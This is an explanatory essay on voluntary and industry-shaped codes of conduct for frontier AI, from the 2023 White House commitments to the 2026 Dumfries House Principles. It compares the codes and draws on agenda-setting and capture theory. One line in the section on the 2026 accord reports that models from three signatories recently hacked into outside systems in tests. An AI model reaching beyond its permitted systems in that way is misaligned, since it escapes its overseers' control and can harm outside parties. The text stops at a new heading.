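# How industry-shaped AI codes set the policy agenda, and the options they leave out

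## What the codes contain and which options they omit

Codes of conduct for advanced AI are published lists of practices that companies promise to follow, or that governments ask them to follow, when building and releasing their most capable systems. The White House announced the first major one in July 2023. Five other well-known codes followed, from the G7 group of large democracies, an international summit in Seoul, the European Union, the White House under a different president and, in December 2026, a British foundation working with King Charles III.

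Most of these codes are industry-shaped, meaning their content draws largely on what developers had proposed or already practised, whoever formally issued the document. For instance, the companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a type of safety policy that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, had each published in 2023. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the newest of the six texts as "closer to a code of values that companies have helped draft themselves" than to Magna Carta, the source of its nickname.

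The codes are similar. Under them, developers test their own models, in some cases decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and report some information about the results. Five other policy options, all familiar from older industries, hardly appear: liability, licensing, independent approval, limits on computing power and pauses. People disagree about why decision-makers so rarely treat these five as open options. Industry capture is one explanation, but there are also more ordinary ones, some of them good.

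### The working parts of a code

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. The models that qualify change as the technology improves. The 2023 White House commitments set a fixed reference point by naming GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, which were then among the strongest models available but are now obsolete. The companies limited their model-specific promises to systems more powerful than those four.

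A developer-run evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own model. Testers might ask the model for help with growing a pathogen, or have it try to break into a practice network. Practitioners call it red-teaming when the testers play the attacker. The company chooses the tests and interprets the scores, though it may invite outsiders to take part.

A threshold is a level of capability, risk or computing power at which a duty begins. Under European law, for example, a chemical plant that stores more than a set tonnage of a dangerous substance must produce a safety report. For an AI model, the threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each threshold.

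A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or a regulator something about its product. For example, a company may have to print a nutrition label on a packet of biscuits, but it can still sell the biscuits.

### Five options from older industries

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. If a manufacturing defect makes a car's brakes fail and the driver is injured, the manufacturer pays. No official has to inspect anything beforehand. The prospect of paying is supposed to make manufacturers careful, and it lets them choose the precautions, since they know the product best.

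Licensing requires developers to get a public permit to build or sell certain models. Pilots need a licence before flying passengers and banks need one before taking deposits, and in both cases the authority that issued the licence can revoke it.

Independent approval means that a body outside the developer must consent before a model is trained further or released to the public. In medicine, a drug company designs, runs and pays for its own trials, then submits the data to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the drug can be sold. Developers of frontier models could likewise keep running their own tests under independent approval, but an outside body, rather than the developer, would make the final decision.

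A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model. Like a fishing quota, it applies regardless of the skill or good intentions of those it binds. People often confuse it with a compute threshold, which only imposes extra duties, such as notifying an authority, on developers who cross it.

A pause halts the development of more capable models for a period or until a condition is met. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the US government paused deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from May until October while it rewrote the safety rules. Oil companies kept their leases, staff and existing wells but could not start new deepwater wells.

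These options can be combined, and each has serious critics. A licensing system can protect large firms from small competitors. Liability comes too late if the harm is large enough to bankrupt whoever caused it. An approval body needs tests it can trust, and tests for AI are immature. If a code omits all five options, its drafters may therefore have considered and rejected them.

### Capture through text and capture through framing

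Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules towards the interest of the industry they govern. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A rule must depart from the public interest, and the industry must have intentionally acted to push it there, so a rule isn't captured just because it suits an industry.

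Lawyers look for capture through text, in which an industry weakens particular clauses. For example, "must" becomes "should", a deadline is pushed back, or an exemption is added for commercially sensitive information. Anyone with two successive drafts can find the change and ask who wanted it.

Capture through framing happens earlier and leaves less evidence. The industry benefits because people have defined the problem so that only some remedies seem to fit. For example, American carmakers and safety campaigners for decades blamed road deaths on careless driving, so the natural remedies were driving lessons and traffic police. Once reformers in the 1960s blamed the same deaths on car designs that failed to protect people in a crash, seat belts and padded dashboards became the obvious things to require. With AI, people who think the problem is that nobody knows what a new model can do will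 ask for tests and reports, while people who see a race in which no company can slow down alone will ask for a limit that binds every company. Neither description is false, but a government that adopts the first may never debate a limit.

### The six texts

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team new models, internally and with outside experts, for dangers including biological, chemical and cyber threats; share information about risks with governments and each other; guard the trained parameters of unreleased models against theft; and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, fund research on social harms, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.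 The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues".

In the Hiroshima code of 30 October 2023, the G7 governments called on any organisation that builds advanced AI to take eleven actions. Much of the list resembles the White House text. Both documents use the same words to provide for public reports on a system's "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and both cover security, content labelling, research on social risks and AI for the world's great challenges. The G7 added risk-management policies, technical standards and protections for personal data and intellectual property. In October, seven governments and the EU were recommending much of what seven American companies had promised in July. The July list became the G7's starting point, perhaps out of deference or perhaps only because of haste and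 convenience.

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if it reached one. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

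The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is by far the longest of the six and the only one tied to a statute. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The code sets out one way to meet those duties. Signatories write a safety and security framework, set criteria for which risks they will accept, evaluate each model against those criteria and send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory unit. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or an early and open search finds nobody qualified. They report serious incidents to the AI Office, and publish summaries of their frameworks and reports where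 that would help assess or reduce the risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. Its odd name reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI in general; on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The accord runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and describes four layers of control:

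1. Internal controls watch a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also the risk that a model hacks into outside systems unintentionally, as models from three of the signatories had recently done in tests.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs what it finds.
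3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that repairs happen.

The design resembles that of a listed firm, which has internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires a listed firm to have its accounts audited, and an auditor who refuses to sign them causes a public crisis. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

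Some outlets called the same agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball used that name in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and took the agreement as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Observers with very different politics describe it in similar terms. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path towards a self-regulation standard and calls the agreement in many ways a positive step. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) present the measures as voluntary commitments in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

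In early December the administration's AI task force added deadlines. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. The evaluators are therefore due a month before the controls they will evaluate. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

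The Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December 2026. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at a Scottish country house in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes discussions on international affairs, then worked out the wording in confidential talks with participants. The ten headings are broad. They state, for example, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", that it must serve people and the environment, that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and that humans must stay accountable "where stakes are ultimate". The document also acknowledges "potential existential risks", as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) notes. Some of the practical implications listed under the headings are quite specific.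 Thesis9, relaying an account in Politico, mentions a right to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education and security, and special protection from manipulation for children and vulnerable adults.

It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, refers to signatories and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed to the text. It also states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

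### The codes side by side

The table compares the six codes on the three common instruments and the five scarce ones. "Duty" means that developers promise the measure or that the issuing body asks it of them, whatever the legal force of the document. "Mention" means that the code contains a weaker version of the measure, or names it without requiring it. "Absent" means neither. Each provision counts once, in the row it fits best. For example, an outside tester without a veto falls under independent approval, and a computing level that triggers paperwork falls under thresholds. The marks for the 2026 accord are based on Mascellino's description of its layers. Those for the Dumfries principles are based on the ten headings, Ditchley's announcement and press accounts of the practical implications, so the full text could still mention a measure marked "absent".

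| Option | White House, July 2023 | G7 Hiroshima, Oct. 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 | White House accord, Sept. 2026 | Dumfries House, Dec. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run evaluation | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty | Absent |
| Thresholds | Mention | Absent | Duty | Duty | Absent | Absent |
| Disclosure to public or regulator | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty | Absent | Mention |
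| Liability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Licensing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent approval | Mention | Mention | Mention | Mention | Mention | Absent |
| Compute limit | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Pause | Absent | Mention | Duty | Duty | Absent | Absent |

None of the six codes includes liability, licensing or compute limits. Governments of different parties, a summit host, the EU and an independent British charity produced these codes over more than three years, so the shared omissions are unlikely to be drafting accidents.

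The codes differ more at the top of the table than the usual summary of them suggests. Only the Seoul and EU texts require developers to set thresholds for danger. The two 2026 documents contain less detail than their predecessors on the common instruments as well. The accord's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and Mascellino's account includes no promise to publish them or send them to an agency. The Dumfries headings call for AI that is "transparent by design" but add no detail.

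The row on independent approval is the most revealing. Five of the six codes have an outsider examine the model or the company's controls, but none lets the outsider stop anything. The provisions vary widely in strength. In 2023 the companies promised to draw on outside experts when red-teaming. The Seoul signatories need only consider external evaluations, as appropriate. The EU code requires external evaluation, with listed exceptions. The 2026 accord makes outside auditing a permanent part of the system, and the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, not just whether one model is safe. This is a real addition for an American voluntary text, and it counts against the claim that such codes only repeat what came before. It still falls short of approval, because an auditor who finds the controls broken reports to the board's committee, and the company may keep training and selling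 while the committee deals with the problem.

Another surprise is that the codes include pauses. In Seoul the companies undertook, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This counts as a duty in the table because it requires a halt until a condition is met, although the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether the condition applies. Whether such a promise constrains companies in practice is a separate debate. The EU code has a similar provision: signatories proceed with development, release or use only if they determine the risks to be acceptable, and otherwise must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards. The G7 governments wrote in their preamble that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but they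 attached no test or procedure, so this counts only as a "mention". All three provisions apply to one model at one company, whereas most people who call for a pause mean a halt across the whole field.

The duties in the EU column are also backed by law. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are serious, but they apply only after a model is on the market. A developer needs nobody's consent to put a general-purpose model on the European market, and the Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations but sets no upper limit on training.

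Several of the codes are presented as temporary. The G7 governments offered theirs as a stopgap while they worked on more lasting rules, and the accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. These passages are some evidence that the companies were not trying to keep legislation away, because companies with that aim would have had reason to leave them out. But the law that the companies foresaw in 2023 covers "substantially the same issues" as their promises, and the law foreseen in 2026 would codify the accord's own four layers. In each case the code sets the topics for the law that might replace it. A legislature could add licensing or liability, but it would have to get those ideas from elsewhere.

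### What an empty cell leaves open

The table records what the documents contain, so it cannot show why an option is missing. Licensing, for example, may be absent because officials proposed it and lost, because companies refused to sign anything that included it, because the drafters judged it a bad idea on the merits, or because nobody thought of it. Only some of these explanations involve capture, and under Carpenter and Moss's test, even a company's refusal would not establish capture without evidence that licensing was in the public interest.

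Some omissions have a legal cause. A company cannot grant itself a public licence, so a voluntary pledge would not be expected to include one. The drafters of the EU code had to spell out duties already in the AI Act, and could not add a permit requirement that legislators had left out. Thesis9 makes a related point about the Dumfries text, arguing that binding rules would have to come from governments and parliaments. It says such a text can give campaigners and regulators a public promise to compare with a company's later conduct.

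This explanation covers fewer of the omissions than it first seems to, because developers could adopt some of the missing options voluntarily. They could promise to release a model only with the consent of a government testing institute, or agree on a ceiling for training runs. They could also accept some liability in advance, as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI did in 2023 when it helped to sell their products. Each promised to cover certain customers' costs if copyright holders sued those customers over AI output. None of the six codes contains a comparable promise to injured strangers. A commercial explanation for this may be as good as a political one, since customers ask for indemnities and strangers are in no position to.

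The choice of rows also affects what a table of the codes shows. One with rows for content labelling, protection against theft and research funding would show many commitments, several of them costly. One with rows for public ownership of AI, or a tax on it, would be nearly blank, but few readers would take the blanks as proof of industry influence, since those ideas have had less support from the start. An omission becomes suspicious when the option had serious backers at the time and then disappeared. The codes are also only one place where policy gets made, so an option missing from every code can still be under consideration in a legislature. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates wrote to Congress in December 2026 to propose, among other things, a standalone AI regulator, in the same week that the Dumfries principles appeared without one.

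Explaining why a code omits an option requires a different kind of evidence, about who proposed the option and where, who objected, and what replaced it. Hearing transcripts, successive drafts and lobbying disclosures provide much of this evidence for some of the missing options. The talks on the Dumfries House Principles were confidential, and most of what the public knows about them is the King's remark that they had included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

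## How choosing the options can outweigh drafting the clauses

Political scientists encountered the problem of the missing option long before AI, when they argued about who ran American cities. Robert Dahl of Yale University studied New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He chose three policy areas (urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations) and traced whose proposals succeeded in each. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city. Scholars who see power as spread out in this way are called pluralists.

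Using Dahl's method, a researcher could count only proposals that reached a decision. Suppose people in a town fear a factory owner so much that nobody ever proposes a tax on factories. The owner has agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which options are considered at all, as distinct from winning a vote between them. The tax is missing from the menu, the set of options treated as open for decision at a given time. A researcher who goes through the council's votes will find no victories for the owner, and may wrongly conclude that the owner has no special influence.

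### From the mobilization of bias to the third dimension

E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, described this kind of power in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), a year before Dahl's book appeared. He argued that every party, committee and voting procedure makes some conflicts easy to fight and others hard. In his words, "organization is the mobilization of bias". SMU's *Schattschneider Reading Questions*, a university course sheet, includes that line and his remark that anyone who defines the subject of a contest also settles who may take part. For example, if a committee treats AI safety as a matter of designing good tests, it will invite engineers but probably not insurers, who would have a lot to say about liability.

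Schattschneider thought that issues compete for space on a crowded agenda, and he called this competition the conflict of conflicts. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* treats the idea as his major contribution. Nobody has to block a proposal to keep it off the agenda, and most fail to get a hearing simply because something else seemed more urgent. But he also noticed that the side winning a dispute in private tries to keep it private, while the losing side tries to draw in the public.

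Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned these ideas against Dahl. They argued in 1962 that power has two faces, and that pluralists saw only the open contests. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) described the hidden face as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The result is a non-decision, in which a demand is kept from reaching the point of decision, as when nobody dares to propose a smoke ordinance to a council. A council that debates the ordinance and rejects it has instead decided to do nothing.

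Their main example came from a small town that two sociologists had studied under the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they kept quiet, and the town had no demands to reject.

Bachrach and Baratz added a prediction that makes the theory easier to test. When a suppressed issue does reach public debate, as Black Americans' demands for equal rights were doing in the South in 1963, people who benefited from its absence are likely to defend their position directly and consciously. That defense leaves evidence, which researchers are most likely to find in cases where an option was raised and then dropped.

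In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson looked for non-decisions by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary took longer because a single company, U.S. Steel, had built the city and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel firms. U.S. Steel mostly avoided taking a position on clean air rather than campaigning against it, and people in Gary who might have raised the issue kept quiet because they expected trouble.

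East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant company, but this is only one pair of cities, and they differed in other ways. For example, Gary had a stronger party organisation, which Crenson thought had helped to keep the issue off the agenda. Researchers can make similar comparisons for AI between a government that took up an option and one that ignored it.

Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, thought Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete because they still looked for people with a grievance, even if those people kept it to themselves. In *Power* (2005; first edition 1974), Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful shape what other people want, so that no grievance arises, and may do so without intending to. For instance, legislators who learned everything they know about AI from developers' briefings might believe that testing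 is the natural remedy and never feel that they had given anything up.

The third dimension of power is the hardest to prove, because the researcher has to know what people would want if nobody had influenced them. Lukes thought the answer was obvious for air pollution, since informed people would rather not be poisoned, but he assumed that they would not lose their jobs in exchange for clean air. A steelworker in Gary might have known how harmful the smoke was and still worried more about his wages.

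### The pluralist reply

Pluralists answered that nobody can observe a non-decision. Countless laws go unproposed at any moment, and a researcher who can pick whichever one seems important can find hidden power anywhere. Bachrach and Baratz had expected this objection. They agreed that a non-decision is invisible, but thought researchers could find people with a grievance, as well as the rules, habits and expectations that discouraged those people from speaking. They later conceded that if everyone in a community holds the same belief, nobody can tell whether the consensus is genuine.

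The objection loses much of its force if researchers keep to omitted options that had serious backers at the time.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected instead that the term "nondecision" confuses covert control by somebody with the general bias of a political system, which may be nobody's doing. He also argued that a careful study of decisions could serve the same purpose. The distinction between control and bias matters for AI codes because a gap left by private lobbying looks just like one left by haste.

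Bachrach and Baratz distinguished power from authority. In their usage, people yield to power because they fear a penalty, and to authority because a demand seems reasonable by their own values. A minister who drops a licensing plan because developers threaten to move abroad has yielded to power. If the developers instead convinced her that no agency could yet run the scheme competently, they had authority, and she may well have made the right choice. To tell which happened, we need to know what the developers said to her and whether it was true.

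They also warned about anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will have an excellent legislative record without having much power. A government may likewise ask companies only for promises it expects them to make, and companies may offer only what they expect the government to accept. When the two sides announce an agreement, an outsider learns little about which of them gave way.

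Groups outside industry can also set the agenda. R Street, an American free-market think tank, worries about campaigners who meet lawmakers repeatedly and shape their first understanding of a new technology. The agenda then tilts towards harms and controls, and established companies can bend the resulting rules to raise competitors' costs. If that is right, a list of options full of licences could also be a sign of capture.

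### One proposer, one vote

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) offers a simple economic model of how much power choosing the options can give. It applies to votes on local spending, such as school budgets. Officials propose a budget, and residents vote yes or no without being able to amend it. If they vote no, the schools get a sum that the law has fixed in advance. Formal models call this fallback the reversion point.

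The model works as follows:

1. Each voter has a favourite level of spending, and likes other levels less the further they are from it.
2. The proposer knows what the voters want and makes a single offer.
3. Each voter compares the offer with the fallback. Her own favourite doesn't help her, because it isn't on the ballot.
4. The proposer chooses whichever offer suits the proposer best among those that would win a majority.

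Suppose the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend, would like a school budget of $6 million. If voters reject the officials' proposal, the budget will be a fallback of $4 million. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept anything up to $8 million, so officials who want the largest possible budget will ask for $8 million. If the fallback drops to $1 million, they can get $11 million. A worse fallback gives the proposer more power because it makes refusal more painful. Romer and Rosenthal drew the conclusion, which they called seemingly perverse, that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, since the officials can then no longer threaten to close the schools.

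Romer and Rosenthal's proposer wants as much as possible, but the same reasoning applies to one who wants little. In an invented example, AI rules are scored for strictness from 0, for no rules, to 10, for the strictest rules anyone has suggested. The median legislator wants 6, and the proposer, perhaps a minister close to the industry, wants 2. The legislature can only accept or reject the minister's proposal, and the fallback if it rejects is 0.

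The minister offers 2. The median legislator wants 6 but can't vote for it. The offer is four points away from what she wants and the fallback is six points away, so she votes yes, as does everyone who wants stricter rules than she does.

Now suppose that campaigners spend a year improving the clauses. They close an exemption and change several uses of "should" to "must", which moves the result from 2 to 2.5. If they had instead won every legislator the right to propose a rival bill, somebody would have proposed 6. In a straight vote, 6 beats any lower number because the median legislator and everyone stricter would support it, and it beats any higher number because the median legislator and everyone more lenient would. Opening the agenda therefore moves the result by four points, compared with half a point for the drafting, though the exact ratio depends on the invented numbers. The drafting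 achieved less because the campaigners could only adjust an offer that someone else had chosen. If they could rewrite it without limit, they would have an open agenda.

Changing the fallback can also affect the result more than drafting the clauses does. Suppose an earlier law will automatically take effect and set strictness at 5 unless the legislature passes something else. The median legislator now accepts only offers between 5 and 7, so the minister must offer 5, which amounts to leaving the earlier law alone. The result moves from 2 to 5, even though the minister's monopoly and preferences are unchanged.

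The table gives the result for other fallbacks. It assumes that the median legislator votes yes when she is indifferent.

| Fallback | Offers the median legislator accepts | Result when the proposer wants 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 |

A very strict fallback is as useful to the minister as a very weak one. If failure to agree meant an automatic ban on all new models, which is 10 on the scale, the median legislator would accept a proposal at 2 to avoid it. People who want strict rules therefore gain most from a fallback that moderate legislators find acceptable.

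If companies in this model already follow a voluntary code worth 2, the fallback is 2 and the minister loses nothing, but a rival bill at 6 would still win if anyone could propose it. The code prevents a stricter law only if it also changes what legislators want, say from 6 to 3. Researchers have run experiments to test whether voluntary rules have this effect on people.

### A proposer who can come back

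Real proposers often get more than one attempt. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who makes an offer in each of several rounds. The winner of each vote becomes the fallback for the next round, and whatever survives the last round becomes law. Even though the legislators vote with the final result in mind, the proposer gets her favourite policy from any starting point, given enough rounds and a condition the paper calls manipulability, which means that for every policy other than her favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer.

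Their opening example has four policies, which the proposer ranks W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. One set of legislators that fits it looks like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Legislator 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Legislator 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The starting fallback is Z, which all three legislators prefer to W. With three rounds, the proposer still gets W by offering Y, then X, then W, and winning each vote. In the first round, the legislators can work out that refusing Y would eventually lead to X, while accepting it leads to W. Legislators 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept. They can't agree to keep Z, because everyone knows that Legislators 2 and 3 would vote for Y over Z in the last round. All three end up worse off than they started, although none of them made a mistake.

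This can't happen on the scale from 0 to 10. When the fallback is 5, the minister wants less and the majority wants more, so no other number pleases both, and extra rounds don't help. But manipulability almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions. It also holds when the proposer can add money or local favours to a bill, and then three rounds are enough under majority rule. A proposer can therefore gain by bundling AI safety with issues such as copyright, child protection and subsidies for data centres.

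The proposer also needs the talks to have a final round. Earlier models without one found that the chance to reopen any deal severely limits her power. Ali and colleagues conclude that a clever proposer would invent a deadline if there wasn't one already. AI summits already have deadlines, but this isn't evidence of manipulation, because summits normally have set dates.

### Where the model fits AI codes badly

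In Romer and Rosenthal's model, one proposer has a monopoly, but in AI policy the White House, the European Commission, state legislators and campaign groups have all put forward plans. Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, although party leaders and committee chairs control which bills get a vote. These leaders and chairs resemble the model's proposer more closely than any company does. A company has to work through them or persuade them that only some options are practical.

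Most of the codes also never went to a vote. Companies signed them and could refuse to, so the government may be the side facing a take-it-or-leave-it choice. An official who has promised the press an agreement by Friday will accept a weak text if the alternative is having nothing to announce. This reverses the roles in the model, but the side that would suffer more from having no agreement still gives up more.

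The fallback isn't always obvious, either. Without a new AI law, ordinary negligence law still applies to developers, but lawyers disagree about how much it requires of them. The fallback is clearest for the EU's code, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. That code is also the most demanding, as expected under the model, although the EU regulates many industries more strictly than the United States does, with or without a code.

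The most serious difficulty is that licensing, liability and compute limits are different kinds of rule and can't be placed on a single line. An economist might want heavy liability and no licences. A large developer might fight liability hard but tolerate a licence that its smaller competitors can't afford. There may then be no option that, like the 6, beats all the others. One majority could prefer licensing to liability, another liability to a compute limit, and a third a compute limit to licensing. An open agenda would then produce no stable winner, and whoever chose the order of the votes might decide the outcome. The invented example therefore probably overstates how much reformers would gain from an open agenda, though not how much somebody gains from controlling a closed one.

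### What researchers have found in AI policy

Two groups of researchers have looked for these kinds of influence directly. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who watch the process closely. The interviews took place in January and February of that year and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a serving and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers. Most worked in the United States, while three came from EU organisations and one from a British organisation. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most at the time.

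Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than anything else. Advocacy, which covers lobbying meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. One interviewee said that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". According to several, companies tell officials that regulation would hand victory to China, host workshops about which risks are most important, and publish their own practices early so that these become the natural starting point for law. The experts cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of this early publication.

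A former congressional staffer described another method, keeping the discussion technical. Companies like to argue about engineering details, where they know far more than anyone else in the room. The staffer compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A European interviewee thought the period before drafting might matter most, because it determines what the draft will look like. Both comments fit the idea that companies exert much of their influence before anyone writes the clauses.

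Yet most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though they worried that it might. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture had already happened, and add that setting an agenda through self-regulation is often beneficial. They did not choose interviewees at random, and giving people a list of mechanisms may have prompted them to mention ones they would otherwise have forgotten. The label "agenda-setting" is also broad, covering everything from slogans about China to the choice of safety metrics. The count of 15 is evidence that informed people saw companies trying to shape the discussion in early 2024, but not that any particular option disappeared as a result.

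In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, revolving doors, ignoring existing law and playing down risks, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then settled their disagreements.

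The study found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. Attempts to shape public debate or expert knowledge appeared in 55 articles. Stories justifying industry's position appeared in 49, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). In eight articles, government officials adopted the industry's framing alongside an argument about competitiveness. The claim that companies can regulate themselves through pledges and codes was one of the less common stories.

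These numbers depend on the readers' judgment and on which articles were chosen. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum and 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge possible sampling bias and state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how it affects policy. Many of their mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's stricter test for capture. For example, a company can exaggerate what its product can do without shifting any rule away from the public interest.

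News reports are also weak evidence of missing options. If ministers meet and nobody mentions liability, a reporter will write about what they did discuss, and the count of mechanisms stays the same. Dahl's list of decisions in New Haven had the same problem. Both studies support the claim that companies put effort into framing, but researchers would need to trace an option's history to find out whether that effort removed it from consideration.

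### Four questions to ask about a missing option

Licensing, pauses, compute limits, liability, slower development and independent approval have each had supporters, and each has a history of this kind. Four questions help to separate agenda-setting power from the more ordinary explanations:

1. **Was the option under live discussion beforehand?** If legislators, officials or well-known experts had recently proposed it, its absence needs explaining. If they hadn't, the pluralists' objection applies, and the drafters may simply never have thought of it.
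2. **Who opposed it, and on what grounds?** Opposition from developers alone suggests one kind of story, and opposition from academics, small firms and civil liberties groups suggests another. The grounds matter because a threat to leave the country is an exercise of power, while a sound argument that the option wouldn't work is a good reason to drop it.
3. **What took its place?** A weaker measure that dealt with the same danger may be an ordinary compromise. A substitute that redefined the danger, so that the original option no longer seemed relevant, is closer to capture through framing.
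4. **What became of it later?** An option that returned within a year or two had only lost its place in the queue. If it came back after an accident, a court ruling or a new law elsewhere, a change in the fallback may have revived it. If it never returned, the reason could be lasting control over the menu, or it could be that people looked at the option again and still thought it was a bad idea.

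## Licensing: from the 2023 Senate hearing to the White House commitments

A leading developer put licensing on the policy agenda, which complicates the view that developers kept strong options off it. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements" for companies that build or release models above a set level of capability. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

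### What Altman asked for

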